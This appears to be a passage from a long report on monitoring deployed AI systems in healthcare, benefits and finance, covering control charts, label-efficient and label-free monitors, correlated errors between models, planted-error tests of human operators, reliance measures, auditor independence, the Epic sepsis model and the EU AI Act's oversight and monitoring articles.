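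Randomisation produced more data on follow-up, the rarer treatment in the simulated practice, so changes in the risk with follow-up were detected sooner. Fewer patients went without follow-up, so changes affecting them took longer to detect. Randomisation made little difference to the over-confidence chart. Feng and colleagues conclude that running this chart on ordinary records would be a reasonable choice for the readmission model, though the hospital might have to recalibrate the model first, because otherwise the alarm could reflect a flaw that was there at launch.

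### Watching only untreated patients

A hospital doesn't need the weights if it tracks how often untreated patients with a given predicted risk have the outcome. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can work even when clinicians use information missing from the records, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose 40% of all patients with a certain score would return to the hospital if untreated, but only 35% of the untreated ones do, because clinicians identify and treat the sickest. If the risk for all these patients rises to 50% and the bias stays at 5 points, the untreated rate rises to 45%, and the chart still shows the 10-point increase.

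The bias may change if clinicians' trust in the model changes. A clinician who used to treat the patients who looked ill and now treats those the model flags will leave a different group untreated. The 2022 paper also uses simulations to examine how too much trust can delay detection, since the chart depends on untreated patients.

The paper tests the chart on real records, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model was left unchanged, but the model's predictions stayed well calibrated when the researchers kept retraining it. A developer who both retrains and monitors a model has to use separate cases for each, or the chart's guarantee against false alarms no longer holds.

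An alarm indicates that performance has changed, but not by how much. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a way to estimate the current figures. They add back the outcomes that the model's alerts prevented:

corrected PPV = recorded PPV + (outcomes prevented ÷ patients flagged)

Suppose a hospital's model flags 500 patients and 120 of them are readmitted, a recorded positive predictive value (PPV) of 24%. The model has led to 400 extra follow-up appointments, each of which cuts a patient's risk of readmission by 20 percentage points, so it has prevented about 80 readmissions. Without those appointments, about 200 of the 500 patients would have been readmitted, a PPV of 40%.

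In simulations where the model raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the recorded PPV was off by about 65% of its true value and the recorded sensitivity by about 40%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values. But the method needs a good estimate of how well the treatment works. If each appointment cut the risk by 10 points rather than 20, the corrected PPV in the example would be 32%. An estimate from ordinary records has the same weakness as the weights, so a lottery for appointments would be a sounder source. The hospital could keep using that estimate as long as the treatment kept working as well.

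### Alarms that stay valid under continuous checking

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch.

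They propose separate tests for changes in the inputs, in the link between inputs and outcomes, and in performance. The performance test asks whether

accuracy before launch − accuracy now > τ

where τ is the largest drop that the hospital will tolerate. With a tolerance of 5 points, a fall from 85% to 82% is acceptable however many cases confirm it. Without a tolerance, a large hospital would eventually get an alarm for a drop too small to matter. Dolin and colleagues also recommend testing whether errors have become concentrated in particular groups. If accuracy falls by 30 points for a tenth of patients and stays the same for the rest, the overall figure falls by only 3 points.

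A standard test of this kind assumes that the hospital looks once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Newer methods allow it to look after every case and stop whenever it likes. One version keeps a running product that starts at 1. In the example where 20% of flags are normally wrong and the hospital fears a rise to 40%, each wrong flag multiplies the product by 2 (0.4 ÷ 0.2), and each correct one multiplies it by 0.75 (0.6 ÷ 0.8). While the error rate is 20%, the average multiplier is

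0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1

so the product has no tendency to grow on average. A theorem then guarantees that the chance of its ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the hospital watches. A CUSUM chart with a fixed limit offers no such guarantee, because it will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

The guarantee can make the alarm slow. If the error rate is 40% from the start, the product reaches 20 after about 30 flags. But the product usually shrinks while the system works well, and after 100 flags at the normal error rate it is typically around 0.0001. If the error rate then doubles, the alarm takes about 116 more flags to go off. Restarting the product at intervals shortens the delay but weakens the guarantee.

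Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, uses both kinds of chart to monitor models that predict which American homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance, and a model can underestimate the total while still identifying the borrowers most likely to do so. Xu runs one chart on the number of early repayments and another on which loans were repaid early, given that number. The bank can adjust the overall level of the predictions if only the number is off, but it needs to re-examine the model if the scores have become less closely linked to early repayment.

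In data from January 2016 to August 2025, the chart for the number raised its first alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one left unchanged since 2015. The other chart, which starts once and never resets, stayed below 20 for both models, so it gave no strong evidence that the link had weakened beyond the tolerance. A third rule, which restarts every month and looks for any change in the link, detected a weakening for the unchanged model in April 2018. This rule guarantees only that false alarms are at least 20 months apart on average.

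Xu's results also suggest that dashboards can mislead managers. Xu simulated repayments with the link held fixed and reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in the retrained model's AUC between 2004 and 2015 (95% interval 57% to 100%). A manager who investigated every dip would mostly have been looking at the effects of chance and changes in the mix of loans. Mortgages are relatively easy to monitor, though, because the bank finds out every month who has repaid, and its forecast probably has little effect on whether a borrower refinances.

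### Getting more from fewer labels

Outcomes are harder to obtain from most operators' systems, and each blind review costs money. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) supplement a small number of reviews by having a second model label many more cases. They then use the reviewed cases to correct the second model's mistakes.

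Suppose the second model labels 1,500 cases, and by its labels the system errs in 10% of them. On another 100 cases that people have reviewed, the error rate is 12% by the second model's labels but 18% by the reviewers' verdicts. The second model therefore understates the error rate by about 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 16%. This correction works on average no matter how poor the second model is, provided the reviewed cases are a random sample and the reviewers are right.

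Zhang and colleagues tested their method on an image classifier, with one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step, while they gradually made the images noisier. The average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, a modest improvement over using the true labels alone, which raised it at about step 800. A monitor with no true labels never raised an alarm.

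In a similar test on a language model that answered questions, the method detected a problem at about step 500 that had crossed the limit at step 280. With true labels alone, detection took until about step 530. More accurate second models shortened the delay. Some of the delay comes from monitoring the average error rate since launch, because a long period of good performance keeps that average low even when recent failures increase.

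An organisation can also choose more carefully which cases to review. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), Marsigli and Lopez de Haro divide cases into groups, pick those within each group that the system seems most likely to have got wrong, and then weight the results to correct for that selection. On a set of handwritten digits where the system was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way were about as informative as 900 chosen at random. The gain is much smaller when the system's uncertainty is a poor guide to its errors, because the cases it got wrong with confidence are then less likely to be reviewed. On breast cancer data, choosing cases by uncertainty alone was slightly worse than choosing at random, although combining it with grouping was 1.65 times as efficient.

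### Monitors that need no labels

The monitors that take the fewest resources don't use true labels. Many track changes in the inputs. Luis and colleagues list earlier projects that tracked the appearance of medical images, the technical data attached to them and the spread of the software's predictions, sometimes with CUSUM charts. *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection* describes a similar approach to cough recordings. This approach measures how much new recordings differ from those used in development, and a CUSUM raises an alarm when the difference grows.

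These monitors can act within hours, well before any outcome is known, and they are good at catching broken data feeds, such as zeros arriving in place of blank fields. But a change in the inputs doesn't always affect performance, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods. For example, a hospital may start seeing more young patients, for whom the system works just as well.

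The opposite and more serious mistake is to miss a real decline in the predictions, which a monitor that looks only at inputs can do. When the link between inputs and outcomes changes, as it can after new treatment guidelines, the predictions may get worse while the inputs look the same.

Some label-free methods are designed to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents one based on disagreement between models. Under certain assumptions, the method is guaranteed to detect harmful changes reliably and to raise few false alarms after harmless ones. An organisation would need true labels to check whether those assumptions hold for its system.

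### A panel of other models

In the Stanford policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) recommend checking medical software against a panel of other models. They trained five models of different designs to find bleeding in the brain and compared their results with those of the monitored software on nearly 3,000 scans. A radiologist can have more confidence in the software's result if all five models agree with it, and should look again if few do. A hospital can use the panel with commercial software whose inner workings it can't see, and could also plot average agreement on a control chart.

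When the software reported a bleed, warnings about low agreement improved accuracy regardless of how common bleeds were. When it reported no bleed, the warnings helped a little if bleeds were common but often did more harm than good if bleeds were rare. Suppose the software clears 10,000 scans and 100 of them contain a bleed. If the panel questions 60 of those and 5% of the scans without one, radiologists get 555 warnings, 89% of them false, and may soon start ignoring them.

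Like the traffic lights that Qazi and colleagues tested, the panel is a second automated output. It helps least when every model makes the same mistake. Fang and colleagues found that the panel tended to make mistakes on scans that radiologists also find hard, such as those with very faint bleeds. Its performance also differed by sex, age and race. It needs no new labels in use, but the hospital has to train it on labelled scans first.

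### Errors that the monitor shares

A monitor that flags disagreement with a system can't detect mistakes it shares with the system. Suppose the system and the monitor each err in 10% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1% of cases, and the monitor would disagree with nine in ten of the system's errors. If both were wrong in 6% of cases, it would disagree with only four in ten.

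Shared errors can also hide a decline. If a scanner update makes a certain kind of bleed harder to see, the system and the monitor might both start missing the same additional 5% of cases. The system's error rate would rise from 10% to 15%, but the two would still disagree in 8% of cases, so a chart of their agreement would not show the decline.

Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying a monitor from another supplier may therefore help less than a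 hospital expects. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark the others, they overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the marker and underestimated that of stronger ones.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't always select that model's answer.

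These figures come from exam questions, so they can't be applied directly to software that reads scans. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, the important measure is how often the models fail on the same cases. Models trained on the same mislabelled archive are likely to do so often. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a check for contradictions in models' answers, since a model that asserts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them. But the check can't detect a mistake that the models share and apply consistently, because it produces no contradiction.

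People can still find such errors by reviewing cases where the system and the monitor agree. In the scanner example, a blind review of 400 such cases, chosen at random, would find about 26 system errors before the update and about 48 after it, if the reviewers could recognise the bleeds that both models missed.

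## Testing the operators with planted errors

Blind reviews, hold-out groups and control charts can show how often a system is wrong, but the number of errors that reach a patient or claimant also depends on how many the operators catch. An organisation can measure how many they catch by planting errors. It gives operators cases with a known answer and a deliberately wrong output, records what they do, and withdraws each case before it affects anyone.

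A hospital could take an old mammogram from a woman with confirmed cancer, remove the software's mark, and put the scan in a radiologist's queue under a dummy name. A radiologist who clears it has made an error of omission. The hospital could test for errors of commission by adding a false mark to an old scan from a healthy woman. It should also plant some cases with correct outputs. Otherwise, a radiologist who rejected every output would get a perfect score.

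The test should record the operator's decision as well as any doubts. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people overseeing a system need both the ability to notice a problem and the authority and means to intervene. A caseworker who suspects a flag is wrong, but refuses the claim because an override needs a supervisor's signature, has not caught the error.

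Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests a similar test in its audit guidance, *Human review*. It says organisations could consider "mystery shopping exercises" that give human reviewers deliberately misleading information.

Planting errors is harder in a benefits office, where a caseworker may phone the claimant and someone would have to play that part. DWP hides its advances model's flags from caseworkers, so planted requests would measure how accurate the caseworkers are on their own, not how well they resist a wrong flag. DWP could still use the results to correct its figures for the model.

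### Threat images at airports

Many airports already test their X-ray screeners with threat image projection (TIP), which adds stored images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. The principle is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it at least to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspection.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how threat image projection works. The system adds an image of a threat to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the system put it there. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.

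Buser and colleagues studied 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests. Those with a TIP score one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item, equivalent to a rise from a 79% chance to about 85%.

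Screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images. TIP scores are therefore better for comparing screeners, or the same screeners over time, than for estimating how many real threats get through.

The study shows that planting is practical on a large scale and that the scores can predict real performance. It does not show how well people resist wrong advice from software, because the X-ray machines at this airport had no automated explosives detection and so gave the screeners no output to follow or reject.

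### Realism

Planted cases that look artificial can inflate the scores. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from their airport and judged 34% unrealistic in some way. Some images had visual flaws, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. Others showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse.

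The same team, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), then measured how much this mattered by showing the images to 83 other screeners in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. Threats at an odd angle to the rest of the bag's contents were easier to spot, but they were so uncommon that they raised the airport's overall detection rate of 88% by only about 1 percentage point. The choice of bag mattered far more, as the detection rate fell by about 10 points when the researchers left out bags with simple contents.

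A hospital could make the same mistake by planting textbook tumours that any radiologist would notice. Real errors made by its own software are better test cases. But the errors that operators have already caught are likely to be the ones that are easy to spot, so a test built from them would overstate the catch rate. Errors found through blind review or later diagnosis are fairer.

Planted images also need replacing. Buser and colleagues found that the detection rate at the airport they studied rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport guaranteed to replace only a tenth of the set each year.

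### Frequency and feedback

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a simulated baggage search in which the share of targets missed quadrupled when the proportion of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Carnegie Mellon University reports a similar effect in simulated video surveillance, where people missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours and 25% when threats were more frequent.

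Planting errors therefore changes the performance it measures. Airports want this effect, and also hope the instant feedback will keep screeners motivated. But a higher detection rate may only mean that people have become more willing to report something. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, and only one worked. It was to insert bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe describe two later studies, one of baggage screeners and one of staff who check cervical smears, in which such bursts did make people better at telling targets from harmless images.

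Chen and Howe's own experiments were less encouraging. Volunteers searched images for simulated tumours. Either two people checked each image, or one person did and also saw many planted tumours, which raised the share of images with a tumour from 4% to 44%. Both arrangements took the same amount of work. With planting, the volunteers found more of the tumours that hadn't been planted but raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with tumours from images without. The experiments were small, with 14 first readers in each and no radiologists. They also compared planting with double reading, so they don't show what planting would add to an otherwise unchanged routine.

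### From catch rate to missed errors

Suppose, with invented figures, that a radiologist catches 26 of 40 planted errors. The catch rate is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 78%. If the software errs in 500 of 10,000 cases, and the planted errors resemble the real ones, the radiologist will miss about 175 errors. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of about 110 to 250 missed errors.

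The figure of 500 has to come from another source, such as blind review. The hospital chose how many errors to plant, so the test measures only the safeguard and can't be used to estimate how often the software is wrong. If the software got worse and erred in 1,000 cases, the catch rate could stay at 65% while the number of missed errors doubled to 350.

The estimate of how many errors get through also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose the 40 planted errors were 20 false marks, of which the radiologist caught 17, and 20 missing marks, of which the radiologist caught 9. If 400 of the software's 500 real errors are missing marks, then at those rates the radiologist will let through 220 of them and 15 of the 100 false marks, or 235 in total. The combined catch rate of 26 out of 40 would give an estimate of only 175, so a hospital should report a separate catch rate for each kind of error.

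### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The simplest measures count how often operators accept or reject correct and wrong outputs. Accepting a correct output is justified reliance, accepting a wrong one is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. The catch rate covers only wrong outputs, so an operator who rejects outputs indiscriminately can still score well. The table compares two operators on 10,000 cases with 500 errors.

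| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 65% | 80% |
| Correct outputs rejected | 5% | 30% |
| Errors that get through | 175 | 100 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 475 | 2,850 |
| d′ | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The last row is a measure from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to report one of them. Here

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs caught) − z(share of correct outputs rejected)

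where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Operator B catches more errors but is worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones. B may still be the better choice if a missed error does far more harm than a needless override. TIP data rarely allow this calculation, because screeners reject many real bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid, and the system can't separate those from false alarms.

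Some operators who accept a wrong output would have made the same mistake unaided. A hospital can account for this, as Cusacovich and colleagues did, by randomly showing or hiding the output and comparing operators' answers with and without it.

### A decision-theoretic measure

Following a wrong output can also be a reasonable decision. If the software is right in 90% of similar cases and the radiologist in 60%, the radiologist should usually follow it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares operators with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

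They define the reliance level as the probability that operators follow the system when their own judgement differs from its output. Unlike the deference rate, this includes cases where the operator thought carefully before following the system. Operators over-rely on the system if their reliance level is above the ideal decision-maker's, and under-rely if it is below.

Suppose a radiologist and the software disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. The image is clear in 60 of them, and the software is right on 80% of those. The image is blurred in the other 40, and the radiologist is right on 75% of those. The ideal decision-maker follows the software on every clear image and the radiologist on every blurred one, which is a reliance level of 60%. The radiologist actually follows the software on 50 clear images and 20 blurred ones, which is a reliance level of 70%.

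| Way of deciding | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follow the radiologist's first judgement | 42 |
| Always follow the software (baseline, R₀) | 58 |
| Ideal choice in each case (R) | 78 |
| Best possible choice at a reliance level of 70% (Rₘ) | 73 |
| What the radiologist actually does (B) | 62 |

The baseline is the better of the two fixed rules, so good judgement about when to follow the software could add up to 20 correct decisions. Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall into two parts:

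reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀) = 5/20 = 25%

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀) = 11/20 = 55%

The radiologist follows the software too often, but following it on the wrong images does more damage. A general warning to trust it less would address only the smaller problem, so teaching the radiologist that the software struggles with blurred images would help more.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Participants followed the advice too often, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, about spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would barely have improved on always following it.

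To use this measure, an organisation has to record each operator's judgement before they see the output. It also needs a realistic mix of cases. If half the planted outputs are wrong but only 5% of real ones are, the ideal reliance level in the test will be far too low for everyday work unless the organisation reweights the results.

### Time per case and other weak signs

Time per case is much easier to collect than results from planted errors. A caseworker who approves a 30-page file in four seconds has not read it. But a normal time doesn't show that the operator checked the output, and an expert may check it faster than a beginner.

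Speed and detection sometimes change together. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people find fewer of them and decide more quickly that nothing is there. But slowing people down doesn't necessarily help. Chen and Howe cite research in which making people search for longer did not reduce misses in a difficult search. In their own first experiment, volunteers who saw planted targets took 22.8 seconds on average to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading, but did not clearly become better at telling targets from other images. Radiologists in the Nottingham mammography study moved their eyes almost as usual while missing far more cancers.

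Checklists are another cheap substitute for testing. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, cite examples such as checking that staff have been trained and that a stop button exists. An organisation can tick both boxes without knowing whether anyone catches errors. They describe an alternative in which staff oversee a system for a set period and the errors the staff detect and override are recorded. They warn that such studies take money and expertise, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that it isn't clear how often to repeat the studies after software updates or staff changes.

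### Objections and safeguards

Operators who expect planted errors may be more alert than usual, which would make the measured catch rate too high. The problem is worst for reliable systems. If software errs in 5% of cases, planting one error per 100 cases barely changes how often operators see errors. If it errs in 0.1%, planting at the same rate makes errors about 11 times as common. A hospital that plants errors permanently at least benefits from the extra alertness in real cases too. One that plants them for a month each year can't assume the result holds for the other eleven, since Chen and Howe report that the effect of a burst of errors fades within a few dozen cases.

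Feedback can also falsely reassure screeners. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the feedback shows that nothing was planted. They recommend frequent covert tests alongside TIP to remind screeners that a threat can be real.

Planted errors may make operators distrust correct outputs. The airport studies don't show whether this happens, because the screeners had no software advice to distrust. A hospital can check by comparing how often radiologists reject correct outputs before and after planting begins. It can also tell the radiologists roughly how many errors it plants and reveal each one right after the decision, so that they don't blame the software.

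Staff may reasonably see the tests as surveillance. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, and EU rules require extra training for those who score too low. Scores used in these ways need to be precise. Buser and colleagues measure precision by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Decisions about individuals require at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took between 357 and 728 images in a six-month period, and in the last of the eight periods no screener had seen enough.

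Few hospitals could plant that many errors. If one radiologist catches 26 of 40 and another catches 30, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 20 points. A hospital can avoid unfair judgements by publishing results only for whole teams and giving individuals their own results privately. Team results can still reveal problems with working conditions. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss aviation security research centre CASRA, describes a study of TIP data in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. Such a decline is a reason to change the rota rather than discipline anyone.

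The most serious risk is that a planted case is treated as real. A false cancer report could reach a real patient's file, or a benefits office could pay an invented claimant. Using archived cases under dummy identities is safer than putting wrong outputs on live ones, because a patient is less likely to be harmed if the case isn't withdrawn. The hospital's software should hold back any report, letter or payment that a planted case triggers, and exclude the case from training data and from statistics on overrides. Someone other than the operators should keep a list of planted cases and check every day that each one has been withdrawn. If one is missing, the hospital should stop planting cases until it is found.

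## Who does the monitoring and what the law requires

The organisation that uses a system can do the monitoring itself or leave it to the vendor, a professional registry, an outside auditor or a regulator. Whoever picks the sample, hides the system's output from reviewers and keeps the list of planted errors can also bias the result, for example by changing what counts as an error.

| Who checks | Access to data | Expertise | Interest in the result |
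|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model and its training data, but outcomes only if customers share them | Knows the system best and local practice least | A bad result costs sales |
| Deploying organisation | Complete case files and later outcomes, but often not the model | Knows the cases but may lack statisticians | Chose the system, but also suffers from its errors |
| Professional registry | A few standard fields from many sites | Knows the profession and can compare sites | Depends on members' goodwill |
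| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Knows measurement but has to learn local practice | Wants to be hired again |
| Regulator | Records it has the power to demand | Spread across many products | May have approved the system |

Vendors may know less about their own products than the table suggests. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on the case of a hiring system built on another company's language model (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). The hiring system's provider is legally responsible for it, but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier. The employer then knows even less. The paper analyses the rules and doesn't measure how often this happens.

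The deploying organisation usually has the best data, since it holds the case files and learns how the cases turned out. It can create some independence by giving the checks to an audit team that reports to the board rather than to the department using the system. This works better in a hospital that wants to know whether the system was worth buying than in a ministry that has already announced savings from it and so has a reason to avoid unfavourable findings.

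How independent outside auditors are depends a lot on who pays them. The best evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which describes an experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were above it. For a random group of factories, the experiment instead assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was above it, and the factories cut their pollution.

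The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. It is also easier to remeasure a chimney's emissions than to recheck a diagnosis. But a health service could appoint, pay and recheck the work of medical software auditors in much the same way.

None of this helps if the auditor uses poor evidence. If an outsider counts how often radiologists agree with the software, automation bias will distort the result, just as it would if the hospital or a national registry such as Assess-AI did the counting.

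### Epic's sepsis model

Hundreds of hospitals used a model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an AUC of 0.63.

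Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 with sepsis, which gives a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so the alert might have sped up treatment in about one flagged stay in 38.

The evaluation was independent of Epic but not of the model's users. The researchers could do the evaluation because they worked at an Epic customer's hospital and had its records. Their reference standard also depended partly on clinicians' decisions, because it relied largely on a public health definition of sepsis that requires blood cultures and several days of antibiotics. It could therefore miss a patient whose infection nobody suspected.

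In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic was changing the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and was advising hospitals to tune the model to their own patients. Bad publicity, rather than a regulator's order, seems to have prompted the changes.

A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found another problem with the original version. The model's AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and it fell to about chance when the study also excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to respond. The model had apparently been relying on tests and drugs that clinicians ordered because they already suspected sepsis. An operator's judgement can therefore distort an evaluation through the system's inputs as well as through the reference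 standard.

### The EU's AI Act and its new dates

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because of its use, for example in credit scoring, public benefits or policing (Annex III). The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

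Having a person make the final decision doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, according to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026). The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission plans separate ones on what providers and deployers must do.

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

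| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, for the uses listed in Annex III | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for the products covered by Annex I | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Guidance and template for providers' monitoring plans | Due by 2 September 2027 |
| Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Due by 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already in use when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit model that had become less accurate through drift.

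The date when Article 72, on monitoring by providers, starts to apply is less clear. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing it, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the article as applying to many Annex I products since 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus postponed both the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check compliance with. Until those apply, it is hard to see what a provider could be penalised for failing to monitor.

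### What Articles 14, 26 and 72 require

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 14*). Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. The article does not require anyone to measure how often operators follow wrong outputs.

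A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Both may know what the system found, so their review is not blind. EU or national law can waive the rule for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the quality of their monitoring depends partly on what the provider writes. A provider could instruct them to conduct blind review of a random sample, or could just ask them to report anything unusual.

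Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months. Six months is long enough to investigate a sudden fault, but not to find out whether most borrowers repaid or whether a patient with a cleared mammogram had a slow-growing tumour. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support it, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

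*Article 72* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) puts the main monitoring duty on providers. They must collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout a system's life, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Each provider must also have a written monitoring plan.

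The Commission was supposed to prescribe a template for these plans in binding legislation. The Omnibus replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, on the grounds that providers need flexibility. The template is due only three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

The monitoring duties in Articles 26 and 72 don't extend to "sensitive operational data" held by police forces and other law enforcement authorities. The Act defines this as data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings, so it probably doesn't cover every closed case. Even so, the company behind a tool that predicts reoffending may never learn what happened to many of the people the tool scored. Only the police, who operate the tool, could then check it thoroughly, unless an inspectorate with security clearance also had access to the data. These articles don't require such an inspectorate.

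### Does the Act require evidence independent of operators?

None of the three articles explicitly requires a provider to compare its system with an independent judgement. A provider could collect agreement rates from its customers every month, analyse them carefully and describe the process in its plan without ever making that comparison.

Article 72 monitoring must check whether a system meets requirements that include an appropriate level of accuracy, under Article 15. A regulator could read this more strictly and argue that a provider has not evaluated compliance if its only evidence is that operators agree with the system. The Commission's guidance could adopt this reading, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

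Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after launch to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into future inputs. But the rule doesn't cover a fixed model whose predictions change the outcomes used to judge it.

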